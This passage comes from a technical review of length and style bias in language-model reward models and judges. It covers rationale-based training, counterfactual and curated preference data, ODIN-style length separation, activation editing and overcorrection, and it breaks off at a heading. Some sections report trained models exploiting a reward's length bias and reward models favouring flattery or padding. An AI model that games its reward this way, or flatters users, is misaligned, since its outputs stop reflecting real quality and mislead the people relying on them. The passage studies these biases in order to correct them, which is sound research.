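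The chat results are more encouraging. The larger judge gained 6.2 points in chat, which accounts for about 70% of its overall improvement on RM-Bench. Reasoning models trained only on verdicts made most of their gains in mathematics and code, so rewarding a judge for giving human reasons may help in chat, where reasoning alone helps least.

Even so, we can't tell from the chat score whether the judge became less dependent on style, because the score averages easy, normal and hard comparisons, and Wang and colleagues break their results down by subject rather than style. If the whole chat gain came from hard comparisons, accuracy on those would have risen by almost 19 points. If it was spread evenly over all three kinds, the judge would be just as dependent on style as before. The average could also hide an overcorrection, as it did for FsfairX, whose overall accuracy didn't change when a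 length correction reversed its bias.

A model can also score high overall without being rewarded for its reasons. The best label-only scalar model in Skywork's second series averages 96.0% across RM-Bench's three levels of style difficulty, compared with 87.1% for the judge here, though the two figures come from different evaluations.

RM-NLHF also improves accuracy in a controlled comparison. It gives the judge a bonus for matching human critiques on top of the reward for a right verdict, so a right verdict with poor reasons still earns something. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the bonus raised accuracy on all seven test sets, and the average went from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The published average of 64.8% doesn't match the seven scores.)

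### How the reasons changed

Training on verdicts alone lowered the judge's rationale consistency. On HelpSteer3, consistency was 25% for the untrained model, 21% after training on verdicts, and 37% after training on verdicts and reasons, so the fair comparison for the new reward is 37% against 21%. On creative writing, a different kind of text with different annotators, the three figures were 24%, 17% and 25%, so the reward mainly prevented a decline. Much of the improvement on HelpSteer3 may therefore come from learning what its annotators tend to mention.

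Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 label the flaws in each reason to see what had gone wrong. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% after training on verdicts alone. It fell to 0.05% when training also rewarded the judge for giving the reasons humans gave.

Reasons about only format, length or tone also became considerably more common after training on verdicts. With the combined reward, they were about as common as in the untrained model. The study's most direct evidence about surface bias is therefore mixed. The reward kept training from making the judge's stated reasons more superficial, but it doesn't seem to have removed the superficial reasons the judge gave before training.

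RM-NLHF had a similar effect on vocabulary. The judge trained on verdicts alone used "comprehensive", "clear" and "detailed" more often, while the one rewarded for matching human critiques used "incorrect" and "unusable" more. It also used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the judge trained on verdicts alone.

A third study from early 2026 repeated the comparison with different data. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and a second model confirms that it named the decisive reason. The paper measures "spurious correctness", the share of right verdicts that come with the wrong reasons. On HelpSteer3, this share was 40.0% for Qwen3-14B before training, 46.9% after training on verdicts and 29.2% after training with R-Align. Accuracy changed much less, from 74.1% before training to 75.5% and 76.3% respectively.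 With the 8-billion-parameter model, training on verdicts slightly reduced spurious correctness, from 45.8% to 44.6%, so it doesn't always make the reasons worse.

### Length of the trained models' answers

A judge's bias matters most when another model trains on its verdicts. Wang and colleagues trained a language model with each of the two larger judges and tested it on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests and creative-writing tasks. On creative writing, the model scored 69.1% with the judge trained on reasons and 62.0% with the verdict-only judge. On the difficult requests, it scored 21.2% and 19.1%, respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals.

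These results don't include answer lengths or a correction for length. The 7-point gain may reflect better writing, since many creative prompts contain requirements that a careless judge would miss. It could also reflect longer or more polished text, if the benchmark's own judge favours that.

In the RM-NLHF experiment, which did measure length, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with each of their two judges and compared the resulting models on Arena Hard v2. Averaged over the four judges that scored the comparisons, the model trained with RM-NLHF won 52.3%, lost 39.4% and tied the rest. It also wrote shorter responses than the other model during training, so extra length can't explain its wins. This is the best evidence from the three studies that rewarding human reasons doesn't simply produce longer answers.

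Shorter responses still don't show that the judge is neutral about length. This DeepSeek model also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so if the published lengths include that reasoning, part of the difference may come from shorter reasoning rather than shorter answers.

Lai and colleagues limited length directly. Their training compares each new answer with a reference answer and counts the new answer as a loss if it is too much longer. The limit is 60% longer for short references and falls to 40% for long ones. On Arena Hard v2, the model trained with their 14-billion-parameter judge scored 60.2%, compared with 55.9% for the model trained with the verdict-only judge. Extreme length can't explain that gain, though answers within the limit could still differ in length. Because of the penalty, the result also doesn't show what the judge would have encouraged without it.

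The gains did not extend to IFBench, a test of following instructions. The model trained with their 8-billion-parameter judge scored 26.9% there, compared with 30.3% for the model trained with the verdict-only judge and 32.0% before training.

Lai and colleagues also argue that the quality of a judge's reasons predicts how well it trains other models, while its accuracy doesn't. On HelpSteer3, the trained model's average performance correlated at 0.95 with the share of pairs on which the judge was right for the right reasons, but at only 0.37 with accuracy alone. That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B, a judge with typical accuracy but poor reasons, whose trained model collapsed. Across the six other judges with published results, the correlations are about 0.90 for being right for the right reasons and 0.81 for accuracy. The quality of a judge's reasons may well help predict a collapse,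 but among judges that trained a model successfully, accuracy predicted performance almost as well.

### Human reasons about length and format

The reasons a judge must match can concern surface features. In another HelpSteer3 example, a user asks in which season of a television series people have their minds wiped for unpaid taxes. One of the four reasons GPT-5 extracted is that Response 2 is too verbose and keeps mentioning "social control". Another is that Response 1 includes an irrelevant detail about a character's father. Both complaints are fair, but a judge that matches them is rewarded for objecting to extra text.

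GPT-5 is instructed to keep only faults, which may tilt the reasons in this direction. Praise such as "more detailed" is dropped, while specific complaints about padding stay. However, complaints about missing content also stay. In a story-writing example, one reason is that the losing answer barely develops its setting, which could favour the longer story. The net effect on length bias depends on which complaints are more common and on whether the judge learns to apply them only where they are true.

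The model that matches reasons is also told to give no credit for vague criticism, so the judge has to be specific to earn any reward. This filter makes it harder to credit the human comments for the improvement. Rewarding the judge for naming any specific, checkable fault might work nearly as well without human comments. The flaw rates fit this explanation, because the largest change was that one-sided praise nearly disappeared, which a rule about specific comparisons could also achieve.

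Style can enter R-Align more obviously. Most of its training data have labels but no human comments, so Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write reasons that justify the known label. Gemini was instructed to put factual and other material differences first and, if it found none, to explain how tone, brevity or formatting justifies the label. R-Align therefore rewards the judge for citing formatting when a label really does reflect it.

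### Whether the stated reasons decide the verdict

Training a judge to match human reasons would reduce surface bias only if those reasons influence its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for matching reasons and ignored its verdict, it began to give verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasons. It had learned to list the faults that humans mention without using them to reach its verdict.

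The product rule discourages this, because a wrong verdict gets no reward. But it checks the reasons and the verdict separately. On a training pair in which the better answer is also longer, a judge could name the worse answer's real fault, choose by length and still receive the full reward. Judging by faults and judging by length lead to different verdicts only when the better answer is shorter. Testing which one a judge relies on would require padding one answer while leaving its faults in place, and the benchmark totals and win rates in these three studies can't substitute for that test.

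## When the explanations themselves praise thoroughness

An explanation can teach a reward model to favour length if it gives length as the reason for a preference. The risk is greatest with post-hoc rationales, because a writer who already knows which response was preferred only has to find some difference in its favour. Length is the easiest difference to see, and even a writer who can't check a proof can see that one version has more steps.

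Longer answers are also easier to defend, because they nearly always contain something extra that the explanation's writer can truthfully praise. To defend a shorter answer for its brevity, the writer has to argue that the other answer's extra text adds nothing.

### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose the longer answer wins 65 of 100 pairs. A language model is told which answer won each pair and writes a rationale for the result. When the longer answer wins, 50 of the 65 rationales praise its detail. When the shorter answer wins, 15 of the 35 rationales praise its brevity. The remaining 35 rationales cite something else, such as a factual error.

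The labels favour length by 65 to 35, or 1.9 to 1. The rationales that mention length favour it by 50 to 15, or 3.3 to 1. The second ratio is the product of two factors:

$$\frac{50}{15} = \underbrace{\frac{65}{35}}_{\text{labels}} \times \underbrace{\frac{50/65}{15/35}}_{\text{readiness to cite length}} \approx 1.86 \times 1.79 \approx 3.33$$

The first factor is the imbalance in the labels. The second is the rate at which the writer praises detail in longer winners, divided by the rate at which the writer praises brevity in shorter winners. If the two rates were equal, the second factor would be 1, and the rationales would favour length as much as the labels do. If the writer praised brevity at a higher rate, the rationales would weaken the link between length and winning.

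This doesn't prove that a reward model trained on these rationales would be more biased than one trained on the labels alone. The model would learn about content from the 35 rationales that cite something else, and the shorter answer won in 20 of those pairs. The result depends partly on which reasons the model learns first.

Just and colleagues compared general rationales with detailed ones that refer to particular parts of the answers. Models trained on the general rationales needed less data to reach a high win rate. The researchers suggest that general rationales are quicker to learn because they repeat the same features, such as clarity and conciseness, from one example to the next. Praise of detail is just as repetitive, so a model might learn to favor detail long before it learns anything from rationales about particular mistakes.

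### Contradictory reasons for one preference

A model that is told which answer was preferred can cite length as either a strength or a fault to justify that preference. In an example from the appendix of Just and colleagues, Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote a general and a detailed rationale for the same preference, on a question about the kidneys, and the two can hardly both be true. The general one praises the preferred answer for simply naming the kidneys and faults the rejected answer for "excessive detail". The detailed one praises the preferred answer for its "clear and detailed explanation" of the hormones involved and faults the rejected answer for not saying which hormones they are.

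The appendix prints two other general rationales, and both also criticize the rejected answer for extra text. This fits the Orca data they come from, where preferred answers are shorter on average. Post-hoc rationales may therefore have exaggerated a preference for brevity, which would help explain why models trained on Orca gave answers less than half as long as the preferred ones. In UltraFeedback the preferred answers are longer, so the same mechanism should have lengthened answers, but training with rationales shortened them. Either those rationales seldom praised detail, or some other effect, such as learning to write short texts, outweighed the praise.

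Ye and colleagues give an example in which Con-J mistakes repetition for reasoning. The question asks for the date 30 days before August 12, 2021. One answer is only "July 12, 2021". The other gives July 13 and repeats it in a second sentence, without showing a calculation. Con-J chose the second answer on the grounds that it offered "a detailed reasoning process" while the first had no detailed explanation.

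The example is listed as a wrong verdict because the label favours July 12. But July has 31 days, so the correct date is July 13, and Con-J reached the right verdict for a bad reason. The example also shows how a wrong label can corrupt a post-hoc rationale. A writer told that July 12 was the better answer could not truthfully defend the date, and would have to invent a mistake in the other answer or praise brevity.

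In a programming example from the same study, Con-J's preference for thoroughness did lead it to choose the answer that the label marked as worse. Its rationale describes the second answer as more concise and says it meets the requirements accurately, but Con-J chose the first for its clearer step-by-step solution and more modular code.

### Agreement with the label is not enough

The mathematical case for rationales doesn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones. In an appendix, Just and colleagues measure how much a rationale adds to what the prompt and answers already reveal about the preference. Write $Z$ for the label, $S$ for the prompt with its two answers, and $R$ for which answer the rationale supports. The added information is

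$$I(Z;R \mid S) = H(Z \mid S) - H(Z \mid S, R)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the label. If the rationale always supports the winner, the last term is zero and the added information is as large as possible.

Every post-hoc rationale for the labelled winner meets this condition, whether the reason given is an arithmetic error in the losing answer or a higher word count in the winning one. If the prompt and answers suggest a 65% chance that the longer answer wins, the uncertainty about the winner is 0.93 bits. The rationale "the longer answer is more detailed" removes all of that uncertainty, as does the label alone.

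They conclude from this analysis that rationales help most when predictions based on the prompt and answers alone are overconfident. That may hold for rationales that identify the real difference between the answers. But if a reward model already relies too much on length, a rationale that praises length will reinforce the mistake.

### Reversing the rationales

Just and colleagues also provide some evidence that the content of rationales affects the trained model. They remark that answers became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness, but they don't compare those rationales with otherwise similar ones that leave it out.

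Their experiment with reversed rationales is more systematic. They rewrote the general rationales to mean the opposite and trained a model on the reversed versions. This model won 10% of comparisons with the model trained on the original rationales and lost 87%. It evidently learned from the content of the rationales, since both versions explained the same preferences.

The experiment doesn't isolate length, because the reversal changed every claim in the rationales, including those about correctness and clarity. The GPT-4o judge was also instructed to favour concise answers. If the reversed rationales praised long-windedness, the model may have lost partly because it wrote longer answers, but the study doesn't report answer lengths for this test. A cleaner experiment would reverse only the statements about length.

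Another model, Zephyr-7B-Beta, won 55–58% of comparisons with the plain DPO model when trained with general rationales, depending on the weight given to the rationales. With detailed rationales, it won only 48–51%. The printed general rationales all contain objections to extra text, so training on them may simply have produced shorter answers, which the judge was instructed to favour. The two Mistral models in the same experiment showed no consistent difference between the two kinds of rationale, which weakens this explanation.

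### How often people mention length and detail

Human explanations often mention length, but the published counts don't separate praise for it from criticism. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, searched for keywords in the justifications that annotators wrote for their preferences. In HelpSteer3, 31.2% of justifications contained a word about length or detail, compared with 49.4% for correctness. The share for length ranged from 21.7% in the multilingual data to 38.0% in code, where the instructions asked annotators to check for sufficient comments. It was 46.5% in the older HelpSteer2 data, but those justifications are more than twice as long, so any keyword is more likely to appear in them.

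The keyword list behind these figures combines "concise" and "brief" with "thorough" and "verbose", so the figures count praise and complaints about both long and short answers and don't measure praise for detail. The two contradictory kidney rationales would both count. Other relevant words fall into different categories, with "complete" and "missing" under correctness and "redundant" and "unnecessary" under coherence.

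The list can also miss praise for extra content. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) prints four examples from the instructions for annotators. Three of the examples pick a winner, and two of those three justifications praise additional content without using any word on the list. In one, the winning answer is about twice as long as the other and "gives additional facts about photosynthesis". In the other, a 50-word answer about renewable energy beats a 43-word one because of its "additional information", even though the shorter answer has points of its own, such as hydro power.

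Under the written rules in the same instructions, however, annotators should penalise unnecessary verbosity and prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers. The full instructions have more examples, so the two that praise extra content may not be typical. But annotators may well learn what a good justification sounds like from the examples as much as from the rules.

UltraFeedback includes short critiques in which GPT-4 explains its ratings of individual answers. There appears to be no published count of how often these critiques praise detail or completeness, or how often the criteria in recent rubric-based reward models favor them.

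### Training on human justifications

If human justifications taught judges to favour elaborate answers, judges trained on them should do worse when the wrong answer is well written. The closest test is in the HelpSteer2 study, where Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the same preferences in several ways. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, whose Chat Hard category includes wrong answers that read well.

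| What the model learned to produce | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning problems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then a sentence giving the verdict | 94.4% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 84.9% | 88.1% |
| Only the sentence giving the verdict | 96.4% | 78.7% | 93.4% | 85.3% | 88.4% |
| Only the number of the better answer | 96.1% | 80.0% | 93.1% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| A score for each answer (scalar, label-only) | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% | 91.5% |

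(The second row isn't free of reasons, since almost half of the verdict sentences contain the word "because".)

Training on human reasons lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points compared with training on the number of the better answer. Most of the loss came from reasoning problems. On Chat Hard, the judge trained on reasons was 2.2 points more accurate, or about ten pairs. This gain is weak evidence against the idea that human justifications make a judge more superficial. It could be due to chance, or to this judge writing out its reasons before deciding.

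The number of justifications per pair made a bigger difference. The judge's accuracy on Chat Hard was 71.7% when it learned from one justification per pair and 82.2% when it learned from up to three. Wang and colleagues think the extra justifications help because they show more varied ways to reach the same preference. If so, variety might also stop a judge from relying on any single easy reason, such as detail. But the judge with more justifications also had more text to train on, which could explain the gain by itself.

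These judges all learned from the same set of human preferences, so the experiment can't show whether more frequent praise for detail leads to more length bias. Testing that would require several sets of rationales for the same pairs, each praising detail at a different rate, followed by a two-sided padding test. The length bias of Auto-J and Prometheus, which learned from text written by GPT-4, doesn't settle the question either, because it could have other causes.

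### Completeness and padding

Praise for completeness can be justified. If a prompt asks for the causes and treatment of a disease, and one answer leaves out the treatment, the other should win for including it. A reward model should learn from a rationale that gives this reason.

The HelpSteer3 instructions separate praise for thoroughness from a preference for length. Annotators rate how wordy each answer is, but Wang and colleagues tell them that this rating should usually have no direct effect on which answer wins. Length may decide only if the answers are tied on everything more important. Missing information counts against an answer's correctness and completeness, while irrelevant or repeated text counts against its clarity. Wordiness is judged relative to the prompt, so two answers of the same length can get different ratings. For example, a plain "yes" to a yes-or-no question is succinct,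 while an answer that restates the question and explains itself is verbose.

A reader can often tell whether extra text completes an answer or pads it by imagining the answer without that text. Con-J's preferred answer about the date could drop its second sentence with no loss to the reader, but the answer about the disease needs its section on treatment to answer the prompt. Many cases are less clear. Additional facts about photosynthesis, for example, may help a student who asked for an explanation, even if the question didn't strictly require them.

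The same detail can also be padding for one prompt and necessary for another. The general kidney rationale implies that the question only asks which organs secrete certain hormones, in which case listing the hormones is optional. If the question had asked what the hormones do, an answer that didn't name them would be incomplete. A fixed length penalty treats both cases alike, whereas a rationale can distinguish them, but only if its writer checks what the prompt asks before praising the detail.

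### Filtering out praise for length

The simplest fix is to delete rationales that mention length or detail. Filtering HelpSteer3 with the keyword list above would remove almost a third of the justifications, including useful complaints about padding. The same filter would keep the two HelpSteer2 examples that praise additional content, because neither contains a keyword.

A language model could instead rate each rationale and discard the bad ones, but its ratings may be too high. Con-J preferred one title for a paper on rural development to another partly because of its "depth of description", and GPT-4o rated the correctness of that rationale 5 out of 5. The praise is vague enough to fit almost any title. It was not a response to length, since the preferred title is two words shorter than the other in the English version that Ye and colleagues print (nine words versus eleven).

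### Requiring a specific error or fact

Better evidence supports rewriting rationales around specific faults. In the Qwen team's experiments with human reasons, training on verdicts alone moved the judge towards generic reasons such as "Response B is more detailed". Wang and colleagues report that when they also rewarded the judge for matching specific human reasons, 98.7% of its reasons cited evidence from the answers.

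The rewriting also removes vague remarks about length before training. In the television series example, one annotator praised Response 1 for being concise. The extracted reasons omit that praise but keep the specific complaint about Response 2's verbosity.

A specific reason can still be irrelevant. Almost every shorter answer leaves something out, so a writer can nearly always name a specific omission. Con-J's criticism that the bare date lacked an explanation is specific and true, but the question asked only for the date. A stricter rule would require the writer to identify the part of the prompt that the answer fails to address, or the statement in the answer that is false. The teacher model in *RightDiff* follows a similar rule, treating length as irrelevant unless the prompt asks for it.

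### Balancing the pairs

Developers could also balance the preference pairs so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. In the invented example, they would discard 30 of the 65 pairs in which the longer answer won. If they choose those 30 at random, about 27 of the remaining 35 rationales for longer winners will praise detail, while 15 of the 35 rationales for shorter winners will praise brevity.

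The labels are now neutral, but the rationales still favour length by 1.8 to 1. Balancing removes only the first factor in the formula and leaves the second, the writer's greater readiness to praise detail. To remove both, developers would have to balance the rationales as well, for example by keeping equal numbers that praise detail and brevity. Even then, the model would be trained on many rationales about length and relatively few about content.

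### Writing the reasons before the label is known

A writer who doesn't know the winner can't tailor the reasons to it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) measures how strongly outside information can sway a judge's verdict. Five language models compared two summaries that had both come from the same language model, but labels attributed one to a language model and the other to a different kind of system. Adding the labels shifted between 29% and 51% of the verdicts' probability towards the summary that the label favoured. One prompting method, SCoT, increased the shift for every model, to as much as 71%, while another, PBP, reduced it the most.

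Those labels identified a text's source, which is less direct than telling a writer which answer people preferred. That information would probably influence the writer even more, because the task is to defend the preferred answer.

Hiding the label doesn't remove the writer's own bias, though. The usual method is to have a model judge each pair without seeing the label and keep the rationales whose verdict matches it, as Con-J does with its unhinted judgments. In the invented example, if a blind writer always cites length and chooses the longer answer in 60% of pairs, regardless of which one people preferred, the kept rationales will include, on average, 39 that praise detail (60% of 65) and 14 that praise brevity (40% of 35). That ratio of 2.8 to 1 is only a little better than the 3.3 to 1 of the post-hoc rationales. If the writer chooses the longer answer 70% of the time, the ratio is worse,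 at 4.3 to 1.

Checking the verdict therefore lets the writer's bias multiply the bias in the labels. The 60% in this example is realistic, since the models Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the verbose version of an answer about that often. Blind writing is most likely to help when the writer has little length bias or can solve the problem, as in much of mathematics. But it can reduce accuracy, because a blind writer may never produce the right verdict for a hard pair. Con-J did worse without its hinted judgments.

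Asking for reasons first can also change the verdict. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), language models stood in for members of the public in an experiment on affordable housing. When they had to give a rationale before their answer, between one-fifth and more than one-third of their main choices changed, and the direction of the change depended on the model. These were opinions about housing, so the figures may not apply to judging answers, but they suggest that blind and post-hoc rationales can differ in verdict as well as in reasoning.

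Another option is to have annotators explain each answer separately. Wang and colleagues ask HelpSteer3 annotators to write 50 to 250 words about the helpfulness of each answer without referring to the other one. This rules out explanations that merely call one answer more detailed than the other, but annotators can still praise an answer for its detail. They also probably know which answer they prefer when they write, because the instructions list the explanations after the ranking. Just and colleagues suggest extending their method to explanations of single answers, such as those in UltraFeedback, in future work.

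## What label-only reward models achieve when their data are corrected

Removing praise for length from rationales takes work that developers could instead put into correcting the preference data. Most experiments in which explanations appear to reduce bias use a label-only model trained on uncorrected data as the baseline, so they show only that explanations are better than doing nothing. A developer choosing between methods needs a comparison with a label-only model whose biases have also been corrected. In the matched JudgeBiasBench runs, one such model, a scalar model trained on bias-aware data, had a lower bias sensitivity rate than the judge trained with explanations on ordinary data.

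### Counterfactual pairs

Counterfactual data augmentation adds training pairs in which the rejected answer has a surface feature that the preferred answer lacks. Bharadwaj and colleagues start from pairs in which neither answer has the feature. GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer to add it, and the preference label stays the same. As with bias-aware data, a reward model that relies on the feature will tend to get these pairs wrong, so training on them reduces that reliance.

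They fine-tuned existing reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. Across five features, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models chose the version with the feature and how often people did fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

The averages hide large differences between features. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

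| Feature | How often the model prefers the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The method clearly worked for jargon and vagueness. For length, the models chose the padded answer less often, but they didn't agree with people much more about which padded answers to reject. For structure, the models already preferred structured answers about as often as people did before the extra training. Every added pair trained them to prefer structure less, so they probably ended up choosing structured answers less often than people did.

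Kim and colleagues use far more rewrites. Suppose a long answer A beats a short answer B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A as A′, which has the same meaning but is about as long as B. If a reference reward model scores B above A′, A probably won because of its length, so they add a pair in which B beats A′ to the training data. They also add pairs in which A beats an equally long version of itself with worse content. Of about 50,000 pairs, 47% met their test for length bias. The final training set had 412,286 pairs.

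On Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a clearly shorter answer, fine-tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%. This removed a strong preference for length, but the model still did no better than chance. Its average on RewardBench was also close to chance, at 48.6% before fine-tuning and 50.6% after, so it had little ability to judge quality once it stopped favoring length.

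The language model trained with the corrected reward nevertheless had a length-controlled win rate of 37.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.0% for the one trained with the original reward, and its answers were 45% shorter. Brevity alone doesn't explain the higher win rate, because a model trained with a version of ODIN wrote even slightly shorter answers and had a win rate of only 12.2%.

### Curated preference data

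*Skywork-Reward-V2* keeps the ordinary preference loss and puts its effort into the data. In the first stage, people check the labels of some pairs, using search engines for facts and having a language model run code. A reward model then trains on labels from language models, and its developers test it against the human labels. They look for more pairs like the ones it gets wrong. If the model gives the right answer a probability $p$, they retrieve up to

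$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

similar pairs. A mistake therefore brings in eight new pairs, a correct verdict at $p = 0.6$ brings in four, and one at $p = 0.9$ brings in one. Language models label the new pairs with similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

After eight rounds, this stage had produced about a million pairs. The second stage used the best reward model so far, and another trained only on human-verified data, to filter tens of millions more pairs without human help. The final models were trained on 26 million pairs.

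These models are label-only, but explanations helped produce their labels. For each pair in the first stage, a language model wrote down what a user would want from an answer and how to decide between the two. People corrected these notes for the pairs they verified. The reward model never receives the notes, so this is not rationale supervision, but it suggests that written reasons can improve labels even when the reasons are left out of training.

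The smallest model in the series has 0.6 billion parameters and scores 74.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 73.4% for J1-Llama-8B, a generative judge more than ten times its size. The 8-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3 scores 82.6%, about the same as the 70-billion-parameter version of J1 (82.7%). These results show that a label-only model can match much larger judges on a benchmark that varies style, but they don't isolate the effect of curation because the base models differ.

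The same study also compared existing 27-billion-parameter reward models built on Gemma 2. The original, trained with the ordinary loss, had a higher average across seven benchmarks than any variant with a modified loss. For this family at least, changing the loss didn't make up for weak data.

### Separating length from the rest of the reward

*ODIN* (2024) gives a reward model two outputs, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. The ordinary preference loss applies to their sum. A second loss pushes length into one of them:

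$$|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})| - \rho(r_L, \text{length})$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score $r_Q$ is uncorrelated with length and the length score $r_L$ is perfectly correlated with it. Developers then discard $r_L$ and train the language model on $r_Q$.

Length can deserve credit when a prompt asks for detail. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps the length score but varies its weight with the prompt. The reward is $r_Q + g(x)\,r_L$, where $r_Q$ is the quality score, $r_L$ is the length score, and $g(x)$ is a weight that the model computes from the prompt $x$. For example, if a long answer has a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 0.8, and a short answer has 1.2 and 0.1, the short answer scores higher when $g = 0$, by 1.2 to 1.0. For a prompt that asks for detail,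 with $g = 0.5$, the long answer scores higher, by 1.4 to 1.25.

On WebGPT, they compared this method with ODIN and with training on length-balanced data. They split the test pairs into two groups by the answers' relative lengths, apparently calling a pair "length-sensitive" when the preferred answer was longer.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, length-sensitive pairs | Accuracy, other pairs | Overall accuracy |
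|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 80.6% | 35.8% | 62.2% |
| Length-balanced data | −0.11 | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.1% |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 54.9% | 61.0% | 57.9% |
| Prompt-dependent length | −0.02 | 69.5% | 53.5% | 63.2% |

The prompt-dependent version has the highest accuracy, both overall and when the two groups count equally. The language model trained with it also did best. GPT-4o preferred its answers in 37% of comparisons with the ordinary model and preferred the ordinary model's in 28%. ODIN lost to the ordinary model by 28% to 31%, and the model trained with length-balanced data lost by 25% to 45%. The length-balanced model's answers were 37% shorter than those of the language model before reinforcement learning.

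A weight that depends on the prompt can also learn the annotators' bias. If they preferred padded answers to legal questions, $g(x)$ would rise for those questions, and the bias would appear as an improvement in accuracy.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, avoid part of this problem by using explicit requests about length. They first replaced every test prompt with the words "empty prompt". Ordinary reward models still matched the human label about 60% of the time, almost as often as with the real prompts. The preferred answer was the longer one in 59.8% of pairs.

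One method trains the reward model by comparing two prompts for the same answer. A preferred answer of 180 words should score lower when the prompt adds "in at most 100 words" than when it sets no limit. For a rejected answer, the added limit is one the answer meets, so the score should rise. The paper introducing this method reports that it reduces length bias and makes the reward model better at checking length instructions. Adding length limits to ordinary preference pairs also helped with length instructions but made the reward model worse at judging content.

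### Editing a trained reward model

Several 2026 methods change a finished reward model's internal signals. Fein and colleagues take the network's activations for padded and concise versions of correct answers and subtract one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ that represents padding. For a new answer with activations $h$, they remove the part that points along $p$ before computing the reward:

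$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The edit needs no retraining, and it also reduces the reward models' bias against hedging. Before the edit, adding a hedge before the right answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model. After the edit removed a direction for hedging, adding the hedge changed accuracy by less than 4 points in all five models.

Flattery was harder to correct. Removing a direction for agreement with the user made the reward models less likely to agree with wrong suggestions, but it also made them less likely to agree with right ones or had other drawbacks. Agreement and correctness apparently share a direction, so a simple projection can't remove agreement without also removing correctness.

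*BIASREDUCER* changes only the weights that turn activations into a score. Liu and colleagues learn a direction for each of several features, then correct for the features that most affect scores on a new dataset. Choosing these features requires no preference labels, and a sample of 200 examples led to the same choice as the full dataset in 97% of trials. Across five reward models, average accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and from 32.8% to 50.8% on user votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. Both tests are one-sided, so neither would detect an opposite bias.

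The edited reward models also worked well for training language models. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with an unedited 7-billion-parameter reward model, and 285 after training with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers from the model trained with the edited reward model highest for quality and found less flattery in them. With Llama-3.2-3B, quality stayed level while verbosity and flattery fell.

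Shinoda and colleagues make a gentler edit that sets fewer than 2% of a reward model's neurons to their median values. On RM-Bench, their smaller model gained 1.9 points on hard comparisons and lost 0.5 on easy ones, while FsfairX lost 0.8 points on hard comparisons. The edit mostly avoids reversing the bias, partly because it corrects so little of it.

### Over-correction

Overcorrecting for a length bias replaces it with the opposite bias. The clearest evidence that this has happened in widely used reward models comes from a mathematics test that Fein and colleagues published in March 2026. The test included concise correct answers, wrong answers of about the same length, and padded correct answers more than twice as long as either. The table shows how often each model chose the correct answer.

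| Reward model | Correct answer concise | Correct answer padded | Padded, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3, 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3, 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1, 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1, 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

The AllenAI model chose the shorter wrong answer in 44% of the padded cases, compared with 19% when both answers were short. The language model that added the padding might also have introduced mistakes, which a good reward model should penalise. But removing one direction from the activations restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models, which would be unlikely if the padded answers were wrong.

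Fein and colleagues blame data curation aimed at verbosity. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models on different data. If they are right, Skywork's models are less suitable as the ideal label-only baseline, because their high scores on RM-Bench's hard comparisons may partly reflect a bias against elaborate answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the scores, because the Llama version also scored 97% or more on the easy comparisons, in which the correct answer is the elaborate one.

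The Skywork Llama model penalised padding in the mathematics test, but its scores on RewardBench 2 correlated positively with length (+0.27). A developer who saw only this correlation would have corrected the model in the wrong direction, by penalising length further. The edit reduced the penalty on padding and raised the correlation slightly, to +0.31.

Reinforcement learning exploits a reward's length bias, whether it favors longer or shorter answers. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) varied the strength of the reward's length correction. The language model's answers grew or shrank depending on that strength, in line with whatever dependence on length remained.

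### Bias substitution
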